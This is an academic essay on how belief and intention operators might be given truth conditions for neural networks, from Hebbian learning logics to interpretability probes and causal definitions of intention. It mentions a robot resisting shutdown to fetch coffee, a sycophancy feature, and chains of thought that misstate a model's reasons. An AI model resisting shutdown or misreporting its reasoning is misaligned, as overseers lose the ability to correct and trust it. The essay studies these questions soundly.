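- Forward propagation, Prop(S), contains S and, layer by layer, every neuron that fires in response to the neurons already in Prop(S).
- Reachability, Reach(S), contains S and every neuron at the end of a path of connections from S, whatever the weights on the path.

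The clauses are then:

⟦¬φ⟧ = all neurons outside ⟦φ⟧

⟦φ ∧ ψ⟧ = ⟦φ⟧ ∩ ⟦ψ⟧

⟦⟨T⟩φ⟧ = Prop(⟦φ⟧)

⟦⟨K⟩φ⟧ = Reach(⟦φ⟧)

T φ, read "typically φ", is short for ¬⟨T⟩¬φ, and K φ, read "the agent knows φ", is short for ¬⟨K⟩¬φ. A formula is true of a network if it denotes all the neurons. Schultz Kisby and colleagues write the conditional φ ⇒ ψ as T φ → ψ, and explain it as meaning that Prop(⟦φ⟧) contains ⟦ψ⟧. But their clauses give this condition for the complements of ⟦φ⟧ and ⟦ψ⟧, because they treat conjunction as intersection, whereas Leitgeb treated it as union. Leitgeb's convention removes the mismatch, with T φ denoting Prop(⟦φ⟧) and K φ denoting Reach(⟦φ⟧). Then bird ⇒ flies is true if the neurons for "flies" activate when the input is "bird".

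The clause for "knows" is possible-worlds semantics with neurons as the worlds. A neuron belongs to K φ if it belongs to φ and so does every neuron with a path to it. This accessibility relation is reflexive and transitive, which makes K φ → φ and axiom 4 valid, but it is not Euclidean, so axiom 5 can fail. A bigger drawback is that Reach ignores both weights and activity. If two networks have the same connections and the same assignment of neurons to atomic sentences, K φ contains the same neurons in both, even if one network is untrained. "Typically" is a better candidate for an operator whose truth depends on what happens inside a network.

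### A network that changes its mind about penguins

The manual for *à la Mode*, a program that checks formulas of this kind against small networks, has an example with eight neurons. Neuron a is active for birds. Neuron b is active for penguins, orcas, zebras and pandas, so we can think of it as a detector of black and white markings. Neurons c, d and e are active for orcas, zebras and pandas respectively. These five inputs feed two middle neurons, f and g, which feed h, the neuron for "flies". A neuron fires if its weighted input is above 0. The connections with non-zero weights are:

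| Connection | Weight |
|---|---|
| a → f | 1 |
| b → g | −2 |
| c → g, d → g, e → g | 3 each |
| f → h | 2 |
| g → h | −2 |

When the input is a bird, f receives 1 and fires, g receives 0 and does not fire, and h receives 2 and fires. A penguin activates b as well as a, but b only lowers g's input further, so h fires again. At this stage the network believes that birds fly and that penguins fly.

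It learns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between any two neurons that are active together:

change in weight from m to n = η · x_m · x_n,

where x is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, and η, the learning rate, is 1 here. Show the network an orca. Neurons b and c are active, g receives −2 + 3 = 1 and fires, and the weight from b to g rises to −1. A zebra raises it to 0 and a panda to 1. The effect on penguins is as follows.

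| Stage | Input | Received by f | Received by g | Received by h | Flies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Bird | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Before training | Penguin | 1 | −2 | 2 | Yes |
| After orca, zebra, panda | Bird | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| After orca, zebra, panda | Penguin | 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | No |
| After one more bird | Bird | 2 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| After one more bird | Penguin | 2 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Yes |

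After the network trains on the three black and white animals, bird ⇒ flies is still true but penguin ⇒ flies is false. The penguin input contains everything in the bird input plus neuron b, so b must have defeated the conclusion. The network learned this exception without training on any penguins. But training on one more ordinary bird strengthens the path through f enough to make penguin ⇒ flies true again.

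### What a network believes after learning

Schultz Kisby and colleagues wanted an exact account of such changes. They add a formula [φ]ψ, "after the network learns φ, ψ holds", where learning φ means repeating Hebb's rule on φ until further repetition makes no difference to how activity spreads. Their central theorem describes where activity spreads from an input B once the network has learned A:

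Prop_after(B) = Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B)))).

The right side refers only to the network before learning. The part of A's pattern that is in its overlap with B's pattern, or downstream of that overlap, is added to the input B. If the two patterns have no neuron in common, learning A has no effect on B. A poster on the same work, *Reduction Axioms for Iterated Hebbian Learning* (2024), gives the example of a network that correctly treats penguins as flightless and then repeatedly receives puffins as input. Because puffins and penguins share features, and "flies" is downstream of those features in the puffin pattern, the network ends up believing that penguins fly.

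The theorem yields five reduction axioms:

[φ]p ↔ p, for atomic p

[φ]¬ψ ↔ ¬[φ]ψ

[φ](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ [φ]ψ ∧ [φ]χ

[φ]K ψ ↔ K [φ]ψ

[φ]T ψ ↔ T([φ]ψ ∧ (T φ ∨ K(T φ ∨ T [φ]ψ)))

Applying these axioms repeatedly pushes [φ] inwards until it disappears, so any statement about what the network will believe after learning translates into a statement about the network as it is now. The translation changes only the "typically" operator. Schultz Kisby and colleagues checked the main theorem and its major supporting lemmas in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They show that the axioms are complete for learning if some set of axioms is complete for K and T together. They leave open whether such a set exists, and Leitgeb's theorem covers only T.

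The theorems also need some strong assumptions:

- Neurons are on or off, with nothing in between.
- The network has no cycles.
- Every neuron connects directly to every neuron in all later layers, including layers further on than the next. The penguin network fails this condition, because its inputs have no direct connection to h.
- Learning follows the simplest form of Hebb's rule, in which weights can grow without limit, and continues to a fixed point.

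*The Logic of Hebbian Learning*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives sound axioms for a single step of learning but does not prove them complete. In a talk, *Logical Dynamics of Neural Network Learning* (2024), Schultz Kisby credits Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré with a soundness proof for networks with graded activations, and lists completeness for such networks as future work. The talk also leaves open how to describe backpropagation, the method used to train practically all large networks. A language model has graded activations and is trained by backpropagation, so the completeness theorems do not apply to it.

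### A general definition of encoding

*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) gives a three-part definition of what it means for almost any kind of network to encode a theory in almost any logic.

- An encoding map i assigns to each state x of the network a set i(x) of interpretations, which are the possible worlds that fit what the state represents.
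- The stable states, X_inf, are those that the network settles into or keeps returning to.
- An aggregation function, Agg, combines the sets for the different stable states into one, usually by union or intersection.

Together they give the network's overall set of interpretations:

M_N = Agg({i(x) : x ∈ X_inf}).

The network is a neural model of a theory L if M_N is not empty and L is true in every interpretation in M_N. It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, the sentences true in every interpretation in M_N are exactly those that follow from L.

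Their simplest example has two neurons, one for the sentence A and one for B. Each has a constant input (a bias) of 2, a connection to itself of −1 and a connection to the other of −1.5, and turns on if its total input is at least 0. If both are off, each receives 2, so both turn on. If both are on, each receives 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so both turn off. If only one is on, it receives 1 and the other receives 0.5, so both are on at the next step. So from any starting state, the network ends up alternating between both on and both off. It encodes "A and B are both true or both false" if the aggregation function is union, but nothing if it is intersection, because no interpretation fits both states.

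Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this with the Necker cube, a drawing that people see in one orientation and then the other. The comparison is fair, but M_N describes the network over the long run, and the network is never in a state that stands for "both or neither". In a network without cycles, the stable states are pairs of inputs and outputs, so M_N summarizes what the network would do across all its inputs. That is closer to Leitgeb's standing beliefs than to what a network believes on one occasion.

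### Any network can encode any theory

The definition is open to a serious objection because it puts almost no limit on the encoding map. Suppose a network has a single stable state x, and let L be any consistent theory. Let i(x) be the set of all interpretations in which L is true, and let i assign anything to the other states. Then M_N is exactly that set, and the network encodes L. This holds for any weights that give the network a single stable state. L could be arithmetic, the rules of chess, a BDI theory in which the network intends to deliver a parcel, or one in which it intends to lose the parcel.

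*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) connects the problem to an argument in philosophy of mind. John Searle pointed out that, if we may pair physical states with computational ones however we like, the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, and a large enough wall is running every program. Hilary Putnam argued similarly that every physical system implements every automaton. Implementing some computation therefore cannot distinguish a brain from a wall. By the same reasoning, encoding a theory of belief cannot make a network a believer unless something rules out most of the possible maps between the network's states and the theory. A parallel result holds for causal abstraction.

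Arbitrary pairings can occur in network units as well as in walls. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the sum. If we count 1 and 2 as "true", the unit computes OR. If we count only 2 as "true", it computes AND. Both choices are reasonable, and nothing in the unit makes one more correct than the other.

### Do restrictions on the map help?

The oldest restriction assigns one neuron to each atomic sentence, as in the two-neuron example. The network can then no longer encode a theory of any shape, because its state fixes how many atoms are true. But the restriction does not settle what the atoms are about. If h in the penguin network is relabelled as "swims", the network believes that birds swim and, after the orca, zebra and panda, that penguins are the exception. Leitgeb's rules for conjunction and implication also allow this relabelling. The completeness theorem does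 not rule it out, since it shows only that some net and some interpretation exist for each theory. *à la Mode* has its user enter which neurons stand for which sentence, which avoids the question.

Requiring one neuron per atom is also too strict for many purposes. A theory about infinitely many objects has infinitely many atoms, and no network has that many neurons. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore allow some neurons to specify what an atom is about while others give its truth value. Suppose a network takes two images of handwritten digits and has one output neuron for "the first is smaller". The objects in the logic are the possible images themselves, and the output determines whether the relation holds between a given pair. This ties the content much more closely to the data and makes ordinary training on labelled examples a way of encoding a theory. The drawback is that only the visible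 neurons, typically inputs and outputs, carry content. The map has to ignore the hidden neurons, which are mostly what a grounded semantics for activations is about.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also suggest that the map might be continuous, so that small changes in state produce small changes in content. Continuity alone is too weak a restriction, because a map that assigns the same theory to every state is also continuous.

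The most promising proposal is to require that an encoding affect how well the network learns its task. D'Avila Garcez and Odense take it from replies to Searle on which a computation in the brain counts only if it benefits the organism. A wall does not benefit from implementing Wordstar, but a network that encodes "rotating a picture does not change what is in it" may well classify new pictures better as a result. They acknowledge that nobody has yet produced general conditions for this. The proposal also relies on more than the spread of activity, which is only part of what makes a state useful to the network and its task.

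### Modal operators and intention

D'Avila Garcez and Odense consider the encoding of ordinary logic well understood. They call the encoding of modal logic, which includes belief and intention operators, "a more open question", especially if the network has to learn the accessibility relation.

Engineers can build a network that computes modal operators. D'Avila Garcez and Odense describe a 2002 design that has a separate small network for each world and links these networks according to an accessibility relation fixed in advance. The robot in the corridor would need four small networks, one for each combination of door and lamp states. A neuron for "the robot believes the door is shut" would fire if the "door shut" neuron fires in both networks that stand for accessible worlds. The truth condition and its physical basis are clear only because the designer built them in. The same is true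 of networks designed to hold intentions. A trained network does not come divided into worlds, so a researcher would have to find the division and the relation before applying the clause for B.

None of the theorems has an operator for intention. Like carried information, forward propagation alone is not enough to define one, because activity may spread to the pattern for "the robot pushes the door" whether that pattern is a prediction or a decision.

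The view also has difficulty explaining commitment to an earlier decision. Leitgeb proved that, once the input is fixed, a finite net without cycles settles into the same state regardless of where it started. If two robots have identical nets of this kind and the same camera image, their nets will settle into the same state, even if a minute ago one robot had decided to deliver a parcel and the other to recharge. The earlier decision can make a difference only if it is fed back as part of the input or has changed the wiring.

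## The view that beliefs and intentions are internal representations with the right role

On a third view, a pattern of activity is a decision rather than a prediction because of its role, meaning what brings it about and what it goes on to cause. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a view of this kind about people. Beliefs and desires, for Fodor, are real internal states that have content and cause behaviour. For a network, the view gives this truth condition:

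The formula I p is true of a network if and only if the network is in a state that has the content p and plays the role of an intention.

The condition for B p is the same with "belief" in place of "intention". Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, say that researchers usually apply such conditions by picking a candidate state and checking it against a list of features that philosophers associate with belief, desire or intention. Friedman and Duede think this method is too fragile.

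### Content and attitude

To apply the condition, researchers must show that R has the content p and that the network's attitude to p is intention rather than, for example, belief or supposition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) shows why they need both. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so researchers can't identify the proposition from the active concepts alone. Even if they know the proposition, they still have to identify the attitude, because a network that represents a certain group as often failing to get loans might believe this or have it as a goal.

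Theories of mental content mostly rely on two kinds of evidence, which Chalmers calls information (what a state correlates with) and use (what it causes). Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition. Use works better for those, but it is often compatible with several different contents. Neither automatically shows whether a state is a belief, an intention or some other attitude. If amplifying an activation pattern makes a model produce text about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats, but the model need not believe or want anything about them.

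### A running log of attitudes

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the search for propositional attitudes in AI systems. He sees its central challenge as thought logging, in which a second system would take in the computational facts about a network, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and list the network's attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program contains a goal of winning the game, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, a goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

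The idea comes from a problem the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network, which gives them a better starting point.

A complete log might be infinite, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the most significant attitudes, or only those active at the time, which a network would encode in its activations. He also describes reason logging, an extension that would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it.

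Each existing method gives part of such a log at best:

- Causal tracing uses patching to find which activations matter for a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. Researchers can then edit the weights so that the model puts the tower in Rome and even advises flying there to see it. But asking the edited model about a tower in Rome does not bring up the Eiffel Tower, so the edit seems to change something narrower than a belief. The method also handles only one fact at a time.
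- Probes need training examples whose truth value the researcher already knows. This is easy for a board game and much harder for most of what a language model discusses. Feng and colleagues (2024) combined probes for names and countries with one that detects which name goes with which country, and could read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The range of possible propositions was still fixed in advance.
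- A sparse auto-encoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. One for the model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, about 100 of them active at a time. Researchers don't need to choose the concepts beforehand, but the units mostly correspond to concepts rather than propositions. Some may not even be concepts. One unit is active when the model is being sycophantic, and a flatterer need not be thinking about flattery.
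- A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, already consists of sentences and may include goals and probabilities. However, it often misdescribes why the model gave its answer, and it probably leaves out many attitudes.

The largest gap concerns attitudes other than belief. Chalmers found no obvious way to extend probes to goals, because a researcher would first need independent information about what the network's goals are. Another obstacle is that content may depend on a system's surroundings as well as its computations. Chalmers would either give the logging system facts about those surroundings or use descriptions that do not depend on them, such as "the clear liquid around here" for water.

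### Four conditions for belief

We need a standard for belief to write a log entry that begins "believes". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a representation in a language model should meet to count as belief-like. Consider a direction in activation space that seems to separate sentences the model takes to be true from those it takes to be false. It could fail each condition as follows.

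| Condition | What it requires | A way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is generally right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs | The direction marks "Paris is in Spain" as true, and makes similar mistakes about many other well-known cities |
| Coherence | The model's representations fit together, with at most minor inconsistencies | The direction marks both "the door is shut" and "the door is not shut" as true |
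| Uniformity | The same kind of representation works across different subjects | The direction separates true from false sentences about cities, but is no better than chance on chemistry |
| Use | The representation helps to produce what the model does | Researchers erase the direction, and the model answers every question as before |

The accuracy requirement concerns how a representation performs in general, so it allows individual beliefs to be false, which the simplest information view did not. The robot with the faulty camera can still believe that the door is shut, as long as the same kind of state is usually right when the camera works.

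Herrmann and Levinstein argue that meeting any one condition is a poor guide to whether an internal representation is a belief. Suppose a probe trained on sentences about cities has only learned to detect pairs of names that often occur together. It would correctly label "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is in Spain" false, but it would also label "Paris is not in France" true, because the names are the same. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that a well-known truth probe failed on negated sentences.

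### Strong evidence of representation, weaker evidence of action

The condition of use connects a representation to what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the evidence for minds in language models is weakest on this condition. They consider separately whether such models have internal representations and whether they have the dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions require.

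Goldstein and Levinstein consider several philosophical theories of representation. An informational theory requires a state to carry information about what it represents. A causal theory requires the thing represented to be what normally causes the state. A structural theory requires relations among states to match relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. A teleosemantic theory requires the state to have a suitable function. Goldstein and Levinstein use interpretability research to argue that language models meet key conditions of each theory. This is a strong way to argue because the conclusion does not depend on which theory is right.

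An agent that wants p should be disposed, fairly reliably across situations, to do what would bring p about if its beliefs were true. A pure language model acts mainly by producing text, which can leave open whether it has such a disposition. If it writes an encouraging message to a student, it may want the student to do well, or it may just be continuing the conversation in the usual way.

Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein think Fodor's view has an advantage, for language models, over views that attribute attitudes based on behaviour. Researchers have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but they have perfect access to the models' internal states. That access would help a great deal if researchers knew what a disposition to act looks like in activations.

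### Williams's five features of intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams draws up a list for intention in *Intention-like representations in language models?* (2026). It has five features:

- Directive function. A belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to match the fridge. An intention to put beer there is supposed to make the fridge match it.
- Distant outcomes. People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
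- Abstraction. A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to get a well-paid job leaves nearly everything open.
- Commitment. An intention settles what to do and persists, as on Bratman's account.
- Planning. It also guides and limits further plans, as Bratman held.

Williams explains these features in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, and applies them to two candidate representations. The first is the function vector. If a prompt contains "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a good model continues with "down". Researchers find the attention heads (the separate units of the attention mechanism) that matter most for this task, average each head's output over many examples, and add the averages together. The resulting vector makes the model produce opposites even without examples in the prompt, so if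 researchers inject it while the model processes only the word "common", the model answers "rare". The second is the output feature, which promotes a particular word in the model's output, sometimes a rhyme that comes several words later.

Williams's verdict on directive function depends on what "function" means. If it only means a causal role, both candidates have one, because activating them produces the corresponding behaviour. In a stricter sense, a state has a function only if it exists because of that effect, as hearts exist because they pump blood. In basic training, a model predicts the next token of text that somebody else wrote and generates no text of its own. Training may therefore have kept the function vector because it improved predictions, and its power to direct behaviour may be a side effect. Training that rewards a model for text it has generated could give the same vector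 a directive function in the strict sense. Williams therefore suspects that some language models have such functions and others do not.

He finds the evidence fairly strong for distant outcomes and abstraction. Friedman and Duede report that the candidates can concern outcomes at least ten tokens ahead. This shows that the outcomes need not be immediate, but ten tokens is less than a typical sentence and far shorter than the span of a retirement plan. The evidence for abstraction is that the same function vector works for "common" and "up", although the right answers have nothing else in common.

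Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles to each other when they came from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A person who intends to give the opposite of "up" presumably has much the same intention in both formats. The function vector is still abstract in Williams's sense, since many different answers can satisfy it, but it seems to be tied to how the question is asked. Opiełka and colleagues identified other vectors, also built from the outputs of attention heads, that represent concepts more stably across formats.

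Of the five features, Williams finds commitment the hardest to establish, a verdict that Friedman and Duede dispute.

### A test of content and role in a coding model

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, tested an internal state for both content and role. They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, lists of two to four sub-tasks, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome. They then identified 122 attention heads whose output, copied from a run in one programming language into a run in another, would make the model start the same sub-task.

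To read the content of these heads' outputs, they summed the outputs at a single token and injected the sum into a separate run of the same model. The prompt of that run asked what operation was being performed and contained no text from the original task. The model's description matched the code it went on to write for a sub-task over 90 per cent of the time when the sum came from three tokens before that code began, and about 60 per cent of the time when it came from the end of the previous line. To test the role of the outputs, they injected those from a Python task into an unfinished C++ program, and the model wrote the C++ version of the same operation in up to 96 per cent of cases. Another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

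This goes well beyond the belief-like states Chalmers had to work with. It is less clear that the attitude is intention. The prompt for the description asked about an operation, so the model would probably have described an operation whatever its attitude was. The transplant is better evidence, but a language model writes by predicting, so a state that makes it predict a palindrome check will usually also make it write one. Williams's question about training therefore applies here too. Sen Sharma and colleagues add that whether the state counts as a goal depends on whether a goal must stay in place throughout the task or may be recomputed along the way.

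### One state, several or none

The truth condition requires some state with the right content and role. Several states can meet it without a problem if they agree. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the 122 heads from reading the task, the model still did most of the sub-tasks correctly, and its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. Other heads could evidently pass on the sub-goal. If two sets of heads carried incompatible sub-goals, and each could cause its own action, the model would intend both. Rao and Georgeff's axiom D rules this out for intentions, but only commitment and planning on Williams's list count against intending both.

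A single state may also fit the list under more than one interpretation of its content. Friedman and Duede point out that a direction that seems to track truth might instead track what experts widely believe. To tell which it tracks, a researcher needs sentences that they know the experts are wrong about. Such sentences are hard to find because researchers usually rely on experts to label sentences as true or false.

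The roles of belief and desire also depend on each other. Suppose the robot pushes a door. It may want the door open and believe that pushing opens it, or want the door shut and believe that pushing keeps it shut. Both pairs explain the push. Defenders of internal representations have a good reply, because they can also examine how the robot's internal states change. If its state about pushing changes in the right way when it sees doors open, that fixes the content of the belief, and the content of the desire follows from the belief and the push.

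If an intention must have every feature on the list, current language models may have no intentions. Williams replies that intention could be a cluster of features that a state has to a greater or lesser extent. It may then be more informative to describe which features a state has than to decide whether it is an intention. That is reasonable for psychology, but I p has to be true or false. A semantics could set a threshold, though any particular threshold seems arbitrary. Cappelen and Dever face the same difficulty with desire. Friedman and Duede list eight features of desire, including a disposition to take pleasure in its seeming that p. A system desires something if it has enough of these features, which leaves borderline cases.

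Chalmers would allow researchers to define new attitudes that fit AI systems better than the everyday ones. On a broad enough definition, even a thermostat represents that it is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. Defining attitudes this way gives the operators clear truth conditions and avoids arguments over whether a network has a mind. But "the network intends p" may then imply much less than it does in Bratman's theory.

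### Belief or acceptance

Acceptance, which Bratman described in 1992, is a particularly hard case for the list of conditions on belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. Suppose the robot has weak evidence that the floor ahead is wet. When it is carrying a vase, it accepts that the floor is wet and slows down. When it is carrying a cushion, it drives on at full speed. The stakes differ, but the evidence is the same, so the robot's belief about the floor should be the same too.

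Friedman and Duede argue that probes cannot currently distinguish belief from acceptance. Acceptances influence what a system does, occur across subjects and have to be somewhat coherent, and many are true. A state could therefore meet all of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still be an acceptance. For example, if a lawyer asks a language model to assume that the defendant is innocent, the model may use that assumption throughout a long legal argument. A probe that classifies "the defendant is innocent" as true during the argument would not show that the model believes it.

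The natural reply is to add to the list the condition that a belief should change with the evidence and an acceptance with the stakes. Researchers could test this by varying either the evidence or the stakes while keeping the other fixed, reading the same state each time. Friedman and Duede consider designing suitable data for this a research task in itself, and stress that it requires observing the system in many contexts. But a defender of internal representations can agree, since researchers would be using those contexts to find out what role the state plays.

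A test for acceptance would have to vary the stakes separately from the evidence. On one theory, people's beliefs are fragmented, so a person may believe something in one setting but not in another. If the robot's state changes between the kitchen and the corridor, it could be an acceptance or a fragmented belief. If the state changes in the same corridor, with the same evidence, when somebody swaps the cushion for the vase, that would point much more strongly to acceptance.

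## The view that intention is defined by what would change the choice

Causal definitions of intention, which don't need a list of features, count an outcome as intended if the agent would choose differently were that outcome going to happen anyway. Suppose the robot pushes the door to get its parcel through, and knows that pushing will scratch the paint. On these definitions, it intends the door to open, because it would have no reason to push if someone else were about to open it. It merely foresees the scratch, because it would still push if someone else were about to scratch the paint.

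### Why foreseen outcomes are the hardest test

An agent need not intend every consequence it expects, but most candidate intention operators have trouble distinguishing intended consequences from those that are only expected. For example, a robot might push a door to open it, equally sure that the push will open the door and that it will leave a scratch. A probe might find both consequences represented in the same activations.

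Cohen and Levesque's logic and Rao and Georgeff's both needed special provisions to stop side effects from counting as intended. If a robot scratches a door while opening it, neither the information its activations carry nor the way activity spreads through the network distinguishes the scratch from the open door. Watching the robot doesn't distinguish them either if it only meets shut doors with intact paint. The two outcomes can be told apart only when one of them would happen without the robot's help.

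### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention with a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. The agent may be unsure about the equations and the background conditions, so it gives each possible combination a probability. The expected utility of an action a is

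EU(a) = Σ Pr(s) · u(w(a, s)).

Here s ranges over the combinations the agent considers possible, Pr(s) is the probability it gives to s, w(a, s) is the world that results if it does a in s, and u is the utility it assigns to that world.

Let O be a set of outcome variables, such as whether the door opens. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if some set O′ that contains O meets two conditions:

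- EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ with O′ fixed as under a), for at least one a′ in REF(a).
- No smaller set contained in O′ meets the condition above.

REF(a) is the reference set, the alternatives we compare with a. "Fixed as under a" means that we work out the result of a′ but give the variables in O′ the values they would have had if the agent had done a. If some alternative is then at least as good as a, the outcomes in O′ were the agent's reason for doing a.

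In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 units to Louis, going to jail is worth −200, and he doesn't care about Sibella. Suppose the bomb is certain to kill both, and planting it carries a 10 per cent chance of jail. Its expected utility is 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80, so Louis plants it. Now compare not planting it:

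| What we fix as if Louis had planted the bomb | Utility of not planting it | At least 80? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| Sibella's death | 0 | No |
| Rufus's death | 100 | Yes |
| Both deaths | 100 | Yes, but Rufus's death is enough |

Louis therefore intends Rufus's death and only foresees Sibella's, although he is certain of both.

If each death were worth 50 units to Louis, fixing one would raise the utility of not planting the bomb only to 50, while fixing both would raise it to 100. The smallest sufficient set would then contain both deaths, so Louis would intend both. This is why the definition allows O′ to be larger than O.

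Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a rule for which value of a variable the agent intends. It is the value with the highest expected utility among those the agent thinks the action might produce. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation therefore intends the patient to survive, even if the patient dies.

Louis's intention depends only on his beliefs, utilities and options when he chooses, unlike a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense. This account is simpler, but it leaves out commitment, since Louis could intend Rufus's death now and lose interest a minute later.

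### Ward and colleagues' revision

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object to the rule about the best value. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm even more utility, although it can't make this happen. The rule implies that when the user falls asleep, the algorithm intends the user to watch, but not when the user stays awake. The rule should attribute this intention only when the user is awake, because that is the only time showing the right videos makes a difference.

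Ward and colleagues therefore define intention for particular settings. A setting e fixes everything the model leaves to chance, such as whether the user dozes off. A policy π is a rule that takes the agent from what it observes to a decision. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of O in setting e if there is a set of variables Y that contains O, and an alternative policy π̂ in the reference set, such that

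E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU with Y fixed as under π in the settings W].

U stands for the utility variables, so the left side is the total utility the agent expects from π. The right side is what it would expect from π̂ if the variables in Y took the values they have under π. W lists the settings in which we fix each variable, and for the variables in O these settings must include e. Both Y and the sets of settings must be as small as possible. Fixing "the user watches" changes nothing in a setting where the user is asleep, so the smallest sets leave that setting out.

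Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They also prove that a chain of causal arrows must run from the decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If nothing Bob values depends on the car, he can't have intended to destroy it. Means to an end do lie on such a chain. For example, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on.

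This definition covers the intention with which an agent acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from an intention for the future, such as planning today to deliver a parcel tomorrow. They argue in an appendix that the definition still captures commitment, because a policy includes future decisions. This commitment is weaker than commitment in Bratman's sense, since an agent can choose a policy today and a different one tomorrow.

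### What GPT-4 and a game-playing agent did

Researchers can't easily examine the causal model that an AI system uses, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Let Γ(M) be the policy that a system adopts in environment M. The system intends an outcome if guaranteeing it changes the policy:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed as under π in the settings W),

again with the smallest possible sets. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system always adopts the best policy, however the environment changes, and chooses π over an alternative only when π is strictly better.

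Researchers tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, by comparing its replies before and after a prompt change meant to guarantee an outcome. They counted a change in the reply's meaning as a change of policy.

| Situation | Added to the prompt | GPT-4's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | Changed from urging the user to get help to recommending aspirin | It intended the user to get help |
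| GPT-4 has the goal of making the user say "banana" | The user mentions a banana | Stopped hinting at bananas | It intended the user to say "banana" |
| The same | The user mentions an apple | Went on hinting at bananas | It did not intend the user to say "apple" |
| A user wants a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | The user already knows how to make C-4 | Changed from translating to refusing | It intended the user to know how to make C-4 |

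These are single demonstrations, not rates over many trials, and the last verdict looks wrong. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it. Or the extra sentence may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harm. Either way, the sentence did more than fix an outcome. The ambulance result is also weak evidence of intention, because a good predictor of medical conversations would change its reply whether or not it intended anything.

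They also applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. One agent was trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it. This is better evidence than the GPT-4 exchanges, since moving a coin is a much cleaner intervention than adding a sentence.

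### Which alternatives, which variables and which utilities?

Whether an outcome counts as intended can change with the reference set even if the agent's beliefs and utilities stay the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs that pay the same. He values the pay at 5 units and the work at -1. One job would also impress his girlfriend, which he values at 3, and the other would please his parents, which he values at 2. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, for a total of 7.

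If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money (worth 5) and to impress her (worth 3), because neither value reaches 7 alone but together they do. If the alternative is the other job, worth 6, he intends only to impress her. Guaranteeing that he impresses her would raise the other job's worth to 9, while guaranteeing the pay would add nothing.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider this flexibility reasonable and suggest comparing an action with a natural default, such as doing nothing, or with what society expects. A language model's alternatives include every reply it could write, and it isn't obvious which of them is the default.

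On this view, what someone intends also depends on which variables the model uses. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, they intend his death.

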